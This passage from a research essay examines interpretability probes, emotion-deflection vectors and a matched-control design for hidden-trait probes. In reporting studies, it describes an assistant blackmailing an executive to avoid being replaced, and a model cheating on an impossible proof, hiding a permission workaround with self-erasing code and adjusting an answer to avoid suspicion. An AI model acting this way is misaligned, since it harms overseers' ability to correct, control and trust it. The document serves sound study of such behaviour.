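The insults also differ from the injustices because they are about the assistant. The five positive prompts on the list are about the assistant too, and all of them praise or thank it. The deflection vectors were active on some strongly positive prompts, which Sofroniew and colleagues can't explain and suspect may reflect a remaining confound. One candidate, which they don't discuss, is that the vectors respond partly to an assistant answering personal remarks with modest composure. The injustice, calm and neutral prompts can't test this because they never mention the assistant. Insults that the assistant answers with open anger would help, because the anger-deflection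 vector should then be inactive if it represents deflection.

### Weak effects on blackmail

An inner emotion should affect what a character does as well as what it says. The researchers tested this with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too readily detects that the scenario is a test. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads the email of a simulated company. The emails show that the assistant will soon be wiped and replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which the assistant could use to blackmail him.

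In one version of the scenario, the assistant used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Moderate steering toward the story-based desperation vector raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward calm lowered it to zero. The deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects. Sofroniew and colleagues take these weak effects as support for their interpretation, because they would expect a vector for internal anger to increase blackmail at high enough strengths.

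But their own anger results don't fit that expectation. Steering with the story-based anger vector increased blackmail only up to a strength of about 0.025 (as a fraction of the activations' usual length), and stronger steering reduced it. At a strength of 0.1, the assistant was so angry that it told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had any leverage for blackmail. If an openly angry model behaves like this, we shouldn't expect a vector for inner anger to keep increasing blackmail at high strengths.

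A weak effect at low strengths would still be evidence against inner anger, but not conclusive, because a vector built from examples of people hiding their anger may also contain their restraint. The anger could then push the assistant toward blackmail while the restraint held it back. Desperation would make a better test, because the story-based desperation vector more than tripled the blackmail rate, and a vector for inner desperation should have a roughly similar effect.

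### Deflection or inner emotion

A stronger argument is that a signal of inner anger should be active whether the anger is open or concealed, and the anger deflection vector is inactive when the anger is open. In a blackmail transcript, the executive angrily reprimands his lover for writing to his work address. The story-based anger vector responds to this email, but the deflection vector doesn't. When the assistant drafts its courteous threat, the deflection vector is active and the story-based vector's activation is low.

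Some of this quiet could come from the way the researchers built the vector. Nobody in their dialogues hides anger behind anger. Speakers with hidden anger therefore display only the other 14 emotions, while speakers in the whole dataset display all 15 equally often. If hidden and displayed emotions simply add together in the activations, subtracting the overall average gives

v = h − d/14

Here h is what feeling anger adds to an activation and d is what displaying anger adds, each compared with the average emotion. Suppose that h and d are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. Someone who feels anger but hides it then scores about 1. Someone who feels it and shows it scores

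1 − 9/14 = 0.36

even though the inner anger is just as strong. If d were 3.7 times as long as h, open anger would score about zero. A perfectly good signal of inner anger would then look like a signal of deflection.

For each emotion, adding 100 dialogues in which the speaker shows what they feel would remove this unwanted term. Removing the story-emotion components should do the same, if the story-based vectors capture open displays. The difference between insults and injustices remained after those components were removed, so the way the vector was built probably doesn't explain it. An inner anger that is present whether or not the speaker shows it doesn't explain the difference either. This makes Sofroniew and colleagues' conclusion more plausible than the hypothesis they started with.

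A probe trained on examples of concealment may have learned a representation that the model uses only when a speaker conceals an emotion. The most useful test case would be a speaker who has every reason to be angry but isn't, and truthfully says so. A vector for an implied but unexpressed emotion should activate for this speaker, while a vector for a concealed emotion should not.

The label "deflection" also only loosely describes some of what the vectors respond to. In a conversation with a user playing a psychotherapist, the fear deflection vector was active when the assistant summoned the courage to voice uncensored thoughts, which is closer to overcoming fear than to denying it. In a programming task with impossible tests, the anger deflection vector responded to remarks such as "I may have misunderstood". The desperation deflection vector responded to nested loops in code. It also responded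 to a puzzle in which the model tried word after word to find one whose letters added up to the right total, although nobody in the puzzle appeared to be hiding anything.

A personality probe trained on concealed traits would have a similar problem, although concealing a trait takes more than a calm answer. If the training speakers are extraverts who act reserved at work, the probe could learn the signs of holding back. It would then give a high extraversion score to a shy person who is keeping an opinion to herself. This is an inference from the results on emotions, and testing it requires examples of people who conceal something but don't have the trait.

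### Situations described in emotional language

In both the word puzzle and Cameron's predicament, the options are running out. Perhaps the vectors track situations of this kind, and look like emotion vectors because people describe such situations in emotional language. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) makes this argument about the main emotion vectors. On this view, a model represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action. A vector derived from stories about desperate people would pick up whichever of these features people associate with desperation.

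The evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model failed at a task, its desperation vector rose while it was stuck and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. In one episode, the model attempted an impossible proof. The vector fell when the model settled on a trivial trick and rose briefly when the trick seemed likely to fail. Hope and satisfaction then replaced desperation as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds the satisfaction odd because the model had achieved nothing, but this is weak evidence against an emotional reading, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

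Steering the model with positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, while negative emotion vectors made it pause and reason. Vectors for rigorous personas had the same restraining effect. Peiris gives the examples of paranoia, an emotional state, and perfectionism, a personality trait. Both might put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. If so, trait vectors may be as hard to separate from situations as emotion vectors are.

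Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat far more often, with little change in tone and no visible sign of desperation. Peiris is less convincing on this experiment, arguing that real desperation should have made the model behave in a visibly desperate way. People can do desperate things while sounding composed. Peiris also reverses the published result by writing that the steering changed the tone of the output and not the behavior.

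Two episodes in the system card would provide a test. In one, the model worked around a restriction on its permissions with code that then erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic examined both with sparse autoencoder features, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but reported no emotion scores for them. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If the emotion scores stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behavior.

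That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the desperation vector tracks situations, because a model might conceal something without any relevant emotion being involved. The two hypotheses are also hard to separate in principle, because having few options left is part of being desperate, and a desperation vector should respond to it to some extent. The earlier overdose example, in which the terror vector rose although the user felt great, is clearer evidence for the situational reading.

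Word statistics alone connect situations with emotions. In Barenholtz's story experiment, the static vectors for the emotion words sorted the stories almost as well as directions built from other stories did, with an AUC 0.04 to 0.13 lower. The stories had to avoid those words, so the match must come from other words associated with them, perhaps including words for situations such as evictions.

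This means that a probe of hidden emotions could be tracking the feeling, the manner of hiding it, or the person's circumstances. Cameron has been passed over for a promotion and has to stay polite in front of a colleague. A vector that tracked those circumstances would respond just as strongly if he had never wanted the promotion.

### Replications in open models

Several groups have found the basic emotion vectors in open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports that the main axis of its vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar organization, by pleasantness and intensity, in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B. A blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, describes an attempt to repeat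 the first part of the Claude study in Llama 3.1 8B.

These vectors come from openly expressed emotion, so none of this bears directly on concealment. Hollowell left out the steering and assistant experiments, and notes that none of eight recent papers building on the Claude study reproduces its full method. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the deflection vectors, which one team found in one closed model. The prompts that generated the dialogues are public, so others could repeat the experiment on an open model.

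The closest parallel in open models may be in a blog post, *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”*. Many chatbots give this stock answer whether a user brings good news or bad, and the post reports that their activations vary with the news even though the answer doesn't, which resembles Cameron's calm. In some models, removing an internal mechanism let the answers vary too. But a model has to represent good news differently from bad to understand the message, so the difference in activations doesn't show that the stock answer conceals a feeling.

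## Building a hidden-trait test with matched controls

The union organizer and the recluse are good test cases for an extraversion probe because their style suggests the opposite of their actual trait. But two characters can't show how much a probe relies on style, and a probe might classify both correctly for the wrong reason, such as detecting the word "outgoing" in a preamble. A useful test needs hundreds of such texts, plus comparison texts that rule out the wrong reasons one at a time. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for a Big Five trait. The design described here is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used on other properties.

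### Crossing the trait with the style

A hidden-trait test can start with 200 everyday topics, such as fixing a dripping tap, that give a character no occasion to be sociable. Each topic gets one short dialogue in two versions. In the gushing version, Nadia tells her neighbor, "Okay, you HAVE to turn the water off first!!" In the flat version, she says, "Turn the water off first." Two preambles, written only after the dialogues, describe an outgoing Nadia and a solitary Nadia. Putting each preamble before each version of the dialogue gives four texts per topic, or 800 in all.

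| | Gushing dialogue | Flat dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing preamble | 200 texts, trait and style agree | 200 texts, trait and style disagree |
| Solitary preamble | 200 texts, trait and style disagree | 200 texts, trait and style agree |

The test uses activations only from Nadia's lines. The probe is trained on the cells where trait and style agree, since most personality probes learn from text of that kind, and tested on the cells where they disagree. A probe that relies only on wording should score near 0% on the second set, because it labels every gushing recluse an extravert and every plain-spoken organizer an introvert. A probe that guesses should score 50%. A probe that responds to content should do about as well as it does on new texts where trait and style agree.

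The two disagreeing cells should be reported separately. A probe that labels everyone an extravert scores 100% in one cell and 0% in the other, and the average of 50% looks the same as random guessing.

Each topic should appear only in training or only in testing, for instance 140 topics for training and 60 for testing, because the disagreeing texts reuse the dialogues and preambles of the agreeing ones. If the tap topic were in both sets, a probe could recognize the effusive dialogue about the tap and repeat its training label. It would then be wrong because it had memorized that dialogue, rather than because it relies on style in general. It could also recognize the preamble and be right without having learned anything about extraversion.

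*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used the same kind of split to study the language model RoBERTa. A grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", coincided with a surface feature, such as the presence of "the", in the training sentences but not in the test sentences. In some versions of the training data, 0.1% to 1% of the sentences were exceptions, where the two features did not coincide. Here, the exceptions would be texts whose style doesn't match the trait, and 1% of the 280 training texts is about three. Adding these texts a few at a time would show how many it takes before a probe stops relying on style.

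The closest published example that uses a probe concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are casual. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts in all four combinations of purpose (test or ordinary use) and format (rigid or casual). Devbunova trained one probe on only the two usual combinations and another on all four.

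| Prompt | Correct, usual combinations | Correct, all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test question, test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary request, casual format | 100% | 100% |
| Test question, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary request, test format | 5.5% | 92.8% |

The first probe behaved almost exactly as if it detected only format. The second did well everywhere, but it could have learned to recognize the datasets, because all the casual test questions came from one dialogue dataset and all the ordinary requests from another. Writing both versions of every dialogue on the same topic avoids this problem.

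Devbunova also rewrote ordinary requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, and the first probe still classified almost none of them as tests. This suggests that the probe responded to layout and hardly at all to tone. An extravert's speech style also has several features, including exclamation marks, length and vocabulary, so it's worth making some extra versions that each change only one of these.

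### What a score near zero means

A score near 0% on the disagreeing cells doesn't show that the activations lack the trait. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

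For rivals, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, a truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the truth.

The extraversion test needs the same second run, with a probe trained on all four cells. If this probe succeeds where the first one failed, the trait was readable and the first probe failed because it was trained on the usual text. If both fail, a linear probe probably can't read the trait from those tokens, at least with this much data. Jayabahu notes that the probe trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The extraversion test can easily equalize the numbers by using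 all four texts from only half of the training topics.

It is also important to train each probe once and leave it unchanged for all the controls. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he refitted it for each wording, but a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the variation therefore came from refitting, not from changes in what the model represents.

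### The size of each effect

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a probe can get 0% even when the trait affects its score. The average scores in the four cells are more informative. These averages are labeled A (trait and style), B (trait without style), C (style without trait), and D (neither).

trait effect = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

style effect = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

Each formula averages the two score differences that result from changing one factor while holding the other fixed. The mixed direction in the earlier arithmetic gave scores of A = 9.1, B = 1, C = 8.1 and D = 0. The trait effect is therefore ½ (1 + 1) = 1.0, and the style effect is ½ (8.1 + 8.1) = 8.1.

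The average can hide a difference between the rows. Suppose the model represents extraversion only while a character acts extraverted, so that B falls to 0. The trait effect is then ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5, even though the probe detects nothing in a plain-spoken extravert. For hidden traits, the relevant number is B − D, the effect of the trait in flat speech.

Each of the 60 test topics gives its own trait effect, so the margin of error should come from resampling topics. A bootstrap draws 60 topics at random, allowing repeats, averages their effects, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages forms the 95% confidence interval. If the effects average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 4, the interval runs from about 0 to 2, so even a real effect could be hard to distinguish from none.

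The four texts on a topic share their dialogues and preambles, so they must stay together when resampling. Writing ten paraphrases of every text would multiply the number of texts by ten but add no new topics. *ControlTrace* (2026), a study of how well AI systems recognize words hidden in images, follows this rule. It used 1,500 images of each kind but only 25 pairs of words, and it resampled the pairs.

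If each of five rounds holds out a different fifth of the 200 topics, every topic is used for testing once, and the interval shrinks to about 0.4 to 1.6. But the five probes share most of their training texts, so this interval is somewhat too narrow. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) avoids this problem by training each probe once on a whole dataset and testing it on an independent one.

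Reporting only the layer with the best test score out of a model's 32 layers can also inflate a result, because that score tends to be partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to choose the layer using only the training data.

### What the preamble gives away

The crossed design already includes one of the most useful controls, identical dialogue under different preambles. The flat instructions for fixing the tap are the same whether the preamble describes Nadia as outgoing or solitary, so they can't contain the kind of traces the writer may have left in most of the emotion scenes. Any difference in score between the two texts must come from the preamble.

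The probe may be responding to a single word retrieved from the preamble, such as "outgoing". A second set of preambles should therefore show the trait through past conduct without naming it, as in "Nadia had people over every night this week, and by the time her train got in on Sunday she knew half the carriage." A probe trained on preambles that name the trait should still work on these if it responds to more than the name.

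Another check is to describe Nadia as *not* outgoing in the preamble, so that the trait word appears but the meaning is reversed. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they didn't. At the emotion word, the emotion vector's activation was similar in both cases in the early layers, but by the late layers it had dropped almost to zero for the negated emotion. A trait probe that uses an early layer might therefore fail this check even if the model processes the negation correctly in later layers.

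Preambles about conduct still have a weakness, because words like "people over" go along with extraversion. The Tylenol prompts, which changed only the dose, suggest a way around this. The equivalent for extraversion could be:

"Nadia received 40 invitations last year and accepted {X} of them."

The probe's score should rise as X goes from 3 to 37. To check that it isn't just responding to large numbers, the test can use the same values in "Nadia received 40 invoices last year and paid {X} of them on time". Paying on time is some evidence about conscientiousness and very little about extraversion, so the score should hardly move.

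The anniversary-party prompts offer a model for testing how long the signal lasts. A trait version could begin "Nadia finds a room full of strangers {exciting/exhausting}", continue with the same account of the tap, and end with a neighbor asking whether she's coming to the street party. Comparing the probe's scores token by token would show whether the trait is active throughout or only returns when the neighbor's question makes it relevant.

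A probe may have more trouble detecting a trait that the model has to infer than one stated in the prompt. In Jayabahu's main experiment, where the prompt stated the bit, the probe trained on both roles was perfect from layer 4 onward. When the model had to infer the bit instead, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16. Conduct and invitation preambles may also require later layers, so failure at one early layer should be given little weight.

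### Imitation and concealment

When Nadia, whom the preamble describes as solitary, gushes about a tap, the model might reasonably infer that the preamble is wrong, since people misjudge their friends and her own words are evidence too. A high extraversion score would then reflect a sensible reading of conflicting information. One way to rule this out is to give her a reason to imitate the style. Suppose she avoids company but demonstrates plumbing tools on a shopping channel that requires its presenters to sound thrilled. Her gushing is then almost no evidence about her character, so if the score stays high, the probe is probably responding to the style itself.

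A probe built like the deflection vectors might make the opposite mistake of scoring concealment as extraversion. A preamble in which a solitary Nadia hides a different trait, such as carelessness, from her boss can test for this. She isn't an extravert, so her score should be low. The test should also include extraverts like the organizer, who speak flatly out of habit and have nothing to hide.

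A good matched control changes only one thing, which is hard to do. *ControlTrace* scrambled the letters of each hidden word to test whether recognition depended on seeing a real word. Accuracy on single answers fell by 23 to 35 percentage points across the four methods it compared. But scrambling the letters also changes the word's shape, so the study couldn't attribute the whole drop to the loss of a real word. Nadia's hidden carelessness has the same problem because it brings a boss into the preamble. The comparison preamble for an extravert who holds back should therefore mention a boss too.

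### Classifiers that see only the words

For its text-only baseline, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fits a logistic regression to the texts' word counts, giving more weight to words that are rare across the dataset (TF-IDF). It also tests pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, and compares the probe with the best of these baselines.

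The extraversion test trains these classifiers on the same topics as the probe, once with only the dialogue and once with only the preamble. When the test includes all four cells, every dialogue occurs once with each trait, so the dialogue classifier gives both copies the same label and must score exactly 50%. Any other score means there is an error in the data. The preamble classifier should be nearly perfect when the preambles name the trait and less accurate when they describe conduct. On the invitations, it should be close to chance if the test uses numbers that weren't in the training texts.

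*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest such baseline. This can change how a result looks. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to distinguish ten emotions in people's descriptions of situations. Its accuracy was 63.6%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Using word counts alone gave 54.6%, so the activations added 9 percentage points.

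A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.816 for its chosen probe, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. It concludes that the probe learned meaningful features rather than spurious ones. But neither baseline describes a prompt's layout very well, and Devbunova's probe shows that layout can be the cue a probe relies on.

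*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes that detect which abilities a question calls for with stronger baselines, including sentence embeddings, which summarize meaning as well as vocabulary. On 220 test questions with misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time and the baselines about 62%. This is much better evidence that the probes detect content than beating word counts on ordinary questions would be. However, embeddings also come from language models, so a probe that failed to beat them could still be detecting content.

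The baseline also needs enough examples. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that a word-count classifier for toxic text improved from an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline trained on 280 speeches will be poor at recognizing gushing vocabulary it hasn't seen, so giving it extra labeled text would make the comparison fairer.

### Random labels

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can also do well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They were studying probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by memorizing them word by word. They then calculated

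selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's higher control score shows that it was much better at memorizing, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

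For extraversion, one could reuse the same 50 names across all topics and give each name a random label. A probe that learns these labels well has plenty of room to memorize names, and might do the same in the real task if Nadia is an extravert more often than not. (Each name should therefore appear equally often with each trait.)

Some researchers doubt that control tasks measure what they should. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create a rather trivial task, best solved by pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

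Another approach is to shuffle the real labels only among examples that match on the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which position can't explain.

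The equivalent here is to shuffle trait labels only among texts with the same style. In the agreeing cells this changes nothing, because every gushing speaker is an extravert and all the labels being shuffled are identical. With all four cells, each style includes both traits, so shuffling can change the labels. For each topic and style, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two trait labels, then retrains the probe and tests it again.

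Comparing a probe with shuffled controls takes many shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that with 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real probe beats every shuffled one. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Fully random labels and control tasks cannot show that a probe is detecting wording rather than a trait. A probe that detects gushing cannot learn random labels assigned to names, so it passes with high selectivity. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, therefore requires as controls both a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences.

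### Checking that the trait is available

If the probe finds no extraversion in the tap dialogue, the preamble may have failed to convey the trait. A positive control can test this by adding "On Friday, Nadia can go to a party where she knows nobody or stay in with a book" after the dialogue, asking the model which she'll choose, and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two answers. Half of the questions should list the party first, in case the model favors the first option.

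Frising and Balcells used a similar forced choice, in which the model picked the five of ten statements that best fit its persona. But some of the statements were about talking little, and a model could choose those just because the dialogue was terse. A choice about Friday night has less to do with how Nadia talks. Style could still affect it, so the formulas for trait and style effects should be applied to the model's answers as well as to the probe's scores.

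Suppose the model has the outgoing Nadia go to the party 95% of the time and the solitary one 10% of the time, regardless of how she talks. Then the context contained enough information to infer the trait. The next step is to run the probe on the final token of the question, where the answer depends on her sociability. If the probe works there but fails during the tap dialogue, the model probably wasn't representing the trait in the same form while Nadia talked about taps. If it fails in both places, the problem is more likely the probe itself.

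The model is also preparing its answer at that final token, so a probe might detect that it is about to output the word "party". Jayabahu dealt with this in the game by assigning new letters to the two answers in every trial, so that the letter didn't reveal the bit. The party and the book can get random letters in the same way. This removes the link to a particular output token, but the probe could still be detecting the choice rather than the trait behind it.

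### Corrections and their costs

Several methods try to remove style from a probe instead of only measuring it. The crossed test can evaluate each one, since a good correction should shrink the style effect and preserve B − D, the effect of a hidden trait.

The most direct correction is to train on all four cells in equal numbers. This removes only the aspects of style the researchers varied. Length often has to be balanced separately. Devbunova's test questions had a median length of 248 characters, while the ordinary requests had a median of 113, so she sorted the questions into 30 length ranges and picked the same number of requests from each. Rewriting texts to balance them can introduce problems. Some of her rewritten requests contained ready-made answers, which partly hid the effect of format. The probe misclassified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed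 the answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

Balancing the training set barely weakens the trait signal if the model represents the trait the same way whether or not it shows. If the model represents the trait only when it shows, half of the extraverts in a balanced set contribute nothing to the trait part of the mean-difference vector, which is then half as long.

Sofroniew and colleagues removed neutral-text directions that accounted for 50% of the variance in their neutral transcripts. Removing such directions can reduce noise from grammar and topic, but their overall findings were the same without this step. As with the slack jaws in the emotion stories, the correction will hardly reduce the effect of gushing. In the earlier arithmetic, the style effect would remain 8.1 if the neutral directions were at right angles to the style direction. If some speakers in the "neutral" transcripts were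 friendlier than others, the correction might also remove part of what distinguishes an extravert.

A more targeted method is to erase a style direction from every activation. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

x′ = x − (x · u) u

The effect of erasing u depends on how u is estimated. Subtracting the average flat text from the average gushing text works in the crossed data, where both groups contain equally many extraverts. In the arithmetic, this difference is b, and erasing it leaves the trait direction a untouched. But if extraverts wrote all the gushing texts and introverts wrote all the flat ones, the difference is a + b. Erasing this direction makes the two group averages identical, which leaves a mean-difference probe no difference to use. Even erasing a correctly estimated style direction removes some of the trait unless the two directions are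 at right angles. Erasing one direction may also not be enough, since punctuation, length and tone can each have their own.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took the opposite approach and chose which directions to keep. They studied deception and sycophancy in small Llama models, not Big Five traits. For sycophancy, they had the model answer questions as characters such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a critic and a blunt advisor, averaged the activations for each character, and found the main directions along which the characters differed. They then reduced each activation to its position along the top three directions and trained probes on those three numbers.

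These probes usually transferred better from one dataset to another than probes trained on full activations, though some did worse on new examples from their own dataset. The researchers also compared them with probes trained on random directions and on the main directions of each dataset. Discarding all but three directions plausibly removes many quirks of a single dataset, but it can't remove a style that the characters share, such as the gushing tone that flatterers tend to use.

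This could make the problem worse for a hidden trait. If expressive extraverts and introverts define the main direction, it will be close to a + b in the arithmetic. Along that direction, the trait alone scores 0.3 and the style alone scores 2.8. Keeping only this direction discards the information needed to separate trait from style, and later balancing cannot recover it. Keeping two more directions might preserve it, but only if the characters varied in trait and style independently.

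### What each kind of probe should do

The table gives the extraversion scores that four hypothetical probes should assign to Nadia. The content reader responds to what the whole text implies about her, and the wording reader responds to how she talks. The preamble-word reader responds to words such as "outgoing" and "solitary" regardless of context, and the concealment reader responds to signs that she is hiding something. A real probe may combine these behaviors, so the differences between rows matter more than whether any one score passes a threshold.

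| Nadia's preamble and speech | Content | Wording | Preamble words | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called outgoing, talks flatly out of habit | High | Low | High | Low |
| Called outgoing, holds back at work, talks flatly | High | Low | High | High |
| Called solitary, gushes because her job requires it | Low | High | Low | Unclear |
| Sociable past conduct, no trait word, talks flatly | High | Low | No signal | Low |
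| Called "not outgoing", talks flatly | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Called solitary, hides her carelessness, talks flatly | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Accepted 37 invitations instead of 3, talks flatly | Rises | No change | No change | No change |

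## Traits trained into a model instead of described in a prompt

Nadia's trait always comes from a preamble, even when the preamble only gives the number of her invitations, so a probe can succeed by retrieving something from that earlier text. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, avoids this. If the examples make the model itself more outgoing, the trait is in its weights and the prompt doesn't have to mention it. When someone asks this model how to fix a tap, the probe has no preamble to retrieve anything from.

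The evidence for the trait must then come from the model's behavior on other prompts. For example, researchers can check that the model prefers group projects to solitary ones, then run the probe on the question about the tap, where the preference doesn't show. Training the trait in also changes which meaning of "personality" they are testing. Nadia's trait belongs to a character, whereas a trained-in trait is the model's own tendency, which is what a developer monitoring an assistant mostly cares about.

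### Steps of the test

For extraversion, the test could run as follows. It is a proposal that borrows parts from studies of other properties.

1. Fine-tune a model on outgoing choices in plain language, such as "I'd rather do it with the whole team."
2. Confirm the trait by offering the model choices on topics that the training examples didn't cover.
3. Collect answers to everyday questions from the trained and untrained models, and keep the questions for which judges can't tell the answers apart.
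4. Run the same probe, unchanged, on both models' activations for those questions.
5. Repeat all this with a model trained on gushing answers that have nothing to do with company, and with one trained on ordinary answers.

The behavioral check is necessary because training sometimes fails to produce a trait, and a probe that doesn't find the trait is then right. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of each of 24 traits. Training for neuroticism didn't noticeably raise it in any of the models, and training for agreeableness failed in two.

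Their study also has a filter that is useful for choosing the questions. Before scoring a trait, their judge model labels whether each answer gives any evidence about it. They discard the answers that give none, but a hidden-trait test would keep only those. A second judge model gave the same label in 98% of cases.

Judges can still miss small differences in wording. If they pick out the trained model's answer in 208 of 400 pairs, or 52%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 57%. That range is consistent with guessing, but also with a slight difference that a probe could detect from thousands of numbers per token. A text classifier trained on many answers from both models is a stricter test. Researchers should also check the chosen questions on fresh answers, since some will have passed by luck.

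A simpler safeguard is to give both models the same text. The researcher runs one finished answer about the tap through each model and records the activations, or records them at the end of the question, before either model starts to answer. Any difference in probe score must then come from the training.

Identical text doesn't rule out style altogether, however. A model that has learned to gush may already represent the coming exclamation marks while it reads the question. This is why the test needs a model trained on style alone. In the earlier arithmetic, the trait added 1 to the score of the mixed direction and style added 8.1. If fine-tuning on anything at all adds another 2, the four possible training sets have these effects:

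| Training examples | Change in probe score | After subtracting the ordinary model's change |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing choices, plain style | 3 | 1 |
| Gushing style, no outgoing choices | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Outgoing choices, gushing style | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary answers | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who trained a model only on gushing extraverts and compared it with the original would see a rise of 11.1 and might attribute all of it to extraversion.

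Each training set also needs several training runs, because a single run can produce an atypical model. Testing one trained model on a thousand prompts mostly provides evidence about that particular model.

### How training moves activations

The model trained on ordinary answers matters because fine-tuning shifts activations partly in ways that don't depend on the trait. Using an earlier version of their data, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the average activation of Qwen3-8B-Base over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly in the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.09 to 0.84. A drift common to all the runs accounted for about half of each shift's length. After they removed it, traits with opposite effects on behavior were no more opposed in the activations than randomly chosen pairs.

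Qwen3.5-9B's behavior also drifted, becoming less caring toward users even after training on examples chosen to bring out no particular trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with preferences for animals. Fine-tuning on data with no intended preference still changed the probabilities the model gave to particular animals. The changes had no consistent direction and were largest for animals that started with high probabilities.

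The model that writes the training examples can also affect the trained model's traits. Hunter and colleagues had three models write answers without any instructions about traits, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. Llama's traits moved toward the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the correlation for the third writer was no better than chance. The same model should therefore write all four training sets in the extraversion test.

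A trait direction may still predict behavior despite this drift. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed their persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for a related method. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

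They took mean-difference directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, sycophancy and confidence, from four original models. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through each model and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the text was always the same and the model hadn't started its answer. They used a separate set of prompts to measure how often each model gave misaligned answers, and counted a model as dangerous if it did so more than 6% of the time.

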